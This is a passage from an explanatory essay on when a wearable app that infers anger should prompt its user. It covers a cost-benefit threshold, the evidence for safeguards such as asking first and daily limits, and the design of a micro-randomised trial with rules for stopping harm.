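A legal prompt can still do more harm than good. Suppose that a prompt brings Ruth a benefit *b* if she is angry and costs her *c* if she isn't, both measured in points on her irritation scale. Sending nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that she is angry, the average value of a prompt is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

The app should send the prompt only if this is above 0, which means that *p* × *b* must be greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. Adding *p* × *c* to both sides gives *p* × (*b* + *c*) > *c*. As long as *b* + *c* is positive, the app should therefore prompt only when

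*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

This is a simple case of a general result by Tang and colleagues, in which an agent switches between two actions at the probability where both are worth the same. In the example of rare anger, 30% of prompts reached an angry person. Whether that is good enough depends on *b* and *c*.

| Benefit if angry (*b*) | Cost if not angry (*c*) | Threshold | Average value of a prompt at 30% |
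|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | Never prompt | 0.3 × −1 − 0.7 × 1 = −1.0 |

If 30% of prompts reach an angry person, the benefit of a correct prompt has to be more than 2.3 times the harm of a mistaken one. At the detection rates from the Melbourne test, about 12% of prompts would reach an angry person, so the benefit would have to be more than seven times the harm. A quiet message that Ruth can ignore might meet that standard, but one that interrupts a meeting probably wouldn't.

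The last row describes advice that makes an angry person angrier, so no detector is accurate enough to make the prompt worthwhile. A programmer who used the threshold formula carelessly could make the app prompt all the time. If *b* is −2 and *c* is 1, the formula gives a threshold of −1, and every probability is above that. The formula fails because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so the software should check the average value directly.

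The average benefit can be negative even if the exercise works for the people who do it. Suppose half of the angry people who get a prompt do the exercise and become 6 points less angry, while the other half resent the prompt and become 8 points angrier. The average benefit is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1. No trial has measured *b* or *c* for prompts triggered by anger, so any threshold a designer chooses today is partly a guess.

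When Ruth drags the slider to 84, she is fairly certain to be angry. Whether the app should offer advice then depends little on the harm a false alarm would do and almost entirely on whether advice helps an angry person, which better detection can't establish.

Waiting can also be worth something. If the app stays silent now, it can look again in ten minutes, when Ruth may be out of her meeting. If that chance is worth *w*, the threshold rises to

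*p* > (*c* + *w*) / (*b* + *c*)

With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, a value of waiting of 0.5 raises the threshold from 20% to 30%. The prompt in the second row of the table would then be no better than waiting.

### How good the evidence is for each safeguard

**Asking before advising.** Suppose again that *b* and *c* are both 1 and the probability of anger is 30%, so immediate advice has an average value of −0.4. The app could instead ask, "Would you like something for that?" Suppose the question does 0.1 of harm to everyone, calm people decline, and half of the angry people accept and gain 1. The average value is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.05. If the question does 0.2 of harm to everyone, the average value falls to −0.05.

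The case for asking therefore depends on whether people mind a question much less than they mind advice. Workers in Harari and Amir's study found an AI's offer of help about as threatening as work it had already done, so asking first may reduce the threat only slightly. But they were imagining help with a presentation, and nobody has compared asking with advising among angry people. Asking still makes sense when the system is unsure, because a "no" corrects the mistake and ends the exchange. Tang and colleagues show that a question has no value as information if the answer can't change what the system does. For example, if an app asks Ruth whether she is angry and shows her the exercise whatever she answers, the question only interrupts her.

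Designers could also ask people in advance, as Shift does by having them choose a song or photo for moments when they are out of control. Asking in advance avoids questioning them then, but no published trial shows whether it reduces anger.

**Acknowledging the emotion first** has the most direct support, because Li and Shih's experiment measured anger and found it fell slightly more when an AI's reappraisal came with validation. But people in that experiment had just described what had made them angry. If the app has only a watch's estimate, "It makes sense that you're angry" could be false, and a calm person might start to believe it. The app should acknowledge anger only after Ruth has reported it. It can also say that the email sounds upsetting without claiming to share her feelings or criticising her colleague.

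The best evidence for making silence the default is the trial in which messages had a negative effect on medical interns who were doing well, although that trial wasn't about anger. But a system that always waits for a request would miss many people. Liu and colleagues, who tested timed help with factual questions, cite earlier survey research in which the share of people who used optional explanations was often below 10%.

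Silence also makes it harder for a system to learn. If the app sends a prompt and Ruth rejects it, the app records a failure, but if it stays silent when she needs help, it records nothing. Tang and colleagues warn that a system trained on visible acceptance will favor moments when people are likely to accept and may overlook other people who would benefit. An occasional question at a random time would reveal some of the missed cases but add another interruption.

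**Daily limits.** No trial has compared limits on anger prompts, so there is no evidence for four a day over two or six. A limit caps the harm from a faulty detector. It also gives designers a reason to have the app save prompts for the most likely cases, because each prompt sent leaves fewer for later. A minimum gap between prompts may matter more. In the invented example of Ruth's watch, an hour without prompts after each one would stop the feedback loop, while a daily limit would end it only once the day's prompts were used up.

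A button marked "I'm not angry" would give Ruth an easy way to correct the inference. Pressing it would stop the prompt and, if it also deleted the inference, keep a false entry out of her record. It wouldn't catch every error, because some people in the skin conductance experiment trusted the system's label over their own judgement. Showing the reason for the inference would also help. If the prompt said "Your pulse is higher than usual" instead of "you seem angry", Ruth could check the inference against what she had been doing, such as climbing the stairs.

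Corrections also shouldn't depend on Ruth noticing every mistake. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that a system's judgement about a user should expire with the situation and never become a lasting label. They make an ethical argument about chatbots that act like caring companions, and don't test it. The argument fits anger well, because a guess that Ruth was angry at 11:40 on Tuesday is of little use by Thursday but could still damage her reputation. They also warn that a protective response can create new harm, and that a colder system isn't automatically safer, since people in distress may feel disbelieved.

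**Keeping data on the device** means Ruth's employer can't chart her readings and a hacker can't steal them from a company server. No trial is needed to show that this works, but the protection is limited. Her partner can still read the message on the screen, so the notification should be worded neutrally, such as "Time for a check-in?" Local storage also doesn't make the readings more accurate. Nor does it make a banned system legal, because the EU's ban applies to inferring the emotion, wherever the data is stored.

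Permission needs similar limits. Tang and colleagues record what a person has explicitly allowed separately from the system's predictions of what they might accept. If Ruth says yes to ten breathing exercises, the app can treat that as evidence that she likes them, but not as permission to read her email or alert her manager.

### A trial that could separate the causes

If people feel worse after an anger prompt, the system may have misread them, chosen a bad moment or sent the wrong message. A micro-randomised trial could distinguish these explanations. Participants would wear a watch that estimates anger. The software would pick some moments when the watch signals anger and some when it doesn't, then randomly choose one of four options:

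| Option | What the person sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Nothing | How anger changes by itself |
| Question only | "How angry are you right now?" | Whether the watch was right, and the effect of being asked |
| Validation only | "If something has upset you, that's understandable." | The effect of acknowledgement without advice |
| Advice | A two-minute breathing exercise | The effect of advice |

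Half an hour later, everyone would get the same question about their anger. Because the immediate question is assigned at random, the answers to it would also show how often the watch was right in the other three groups, without interrupting them. Ruth's slider app couldn't run this version of the trial because it has to ask everyone a question before it can infer anything.

Suppose the trial produced these average anger ratings, from 0 to 100, at the later question:

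| Moment | No prompt | Question only | Validation only | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch signals anger | 50 | 50 | 46 | 48 |
| Watch signals no anger | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |

Advice would have lowered anger by 2 points when the watch signalled anger and raised it by 3 when it didn't, a 5-point difference due to timing. Content would also have mattered, because validation would have worked better than advice when the watch signalled anger.

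The same results would give a rough threshold for giving advice. If almost nobody was angry when the watch signalled no anger, advice leaves a calm person about 3 points worse off. If 30% were angry when it did signal anger, the 2-point gain means that 0.3 × *b* − 0.7 × 3 = 2, where *b* is the benefit to an angry person, so *b* is about 13.7. The app should then give advice when the probability of anger is above 3 / (13.7 + 3), or about 18%. This assumes that false alarms do as much harm as prompts at other calm moments, which may be wrong if many false alarms happen while people are rushing upstairs.

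The trial would need about 390 replies per option to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two options, assuming ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting a timing difference of that size would take about 6,300 replies across all eight combinations. With 200 people, two randomised moments a day and replies to 70% of the later questions, collecting these replies would take a little over three weeks. In practice it would take longer, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

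Researchers should also compare how many people answer the later question after each option, since annoyed people may not reply.

Given how rarely researchers report adverse events in this field, the plan should set rules for harm before anyone enrols:

- A participant can stop the prompts with one tap and stay in the study.
- The software stops giving someone advice after three prompts that each come before a rise of 20 points or more. Chance will trigger this rule for some people, but they lose little.
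- If someone reports violence or thoughts of suicide, a trained person contacts them, in a way that the researchers have explained at the start.
- An independent committee regularly compares the options and drops advice if it clearly raises anger.
- The software sends nothing while a participant is driving.

Like other micro-randomised trials, this one can't show by itself whether the whole system makes people worse over several weeks. To find out, the researchers need a second group, also chosen at random, with no watch and no prompts. Everyone would complete an anger questionnaire at the start and after six weeks. The researchers would decide in advance how large a rise counts as getting worse, then report how many people in each group exceeded it, along with everyone who dropped out.

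A European university could probably run such a trial under the AI Act's exemption for systems used solely for scientific research. A company testing a new watch on its own staff would have more trouble, because the separate exemption for testing products before sale doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

Even this trial could miss harm. With 200 people in each group and 9% of those without prompts getting worse, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if the rate were about twice as high among those with prompts. They should therefore publish how many people got worse in each group, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, so that reviewers can later combine the counts with results from other trials.
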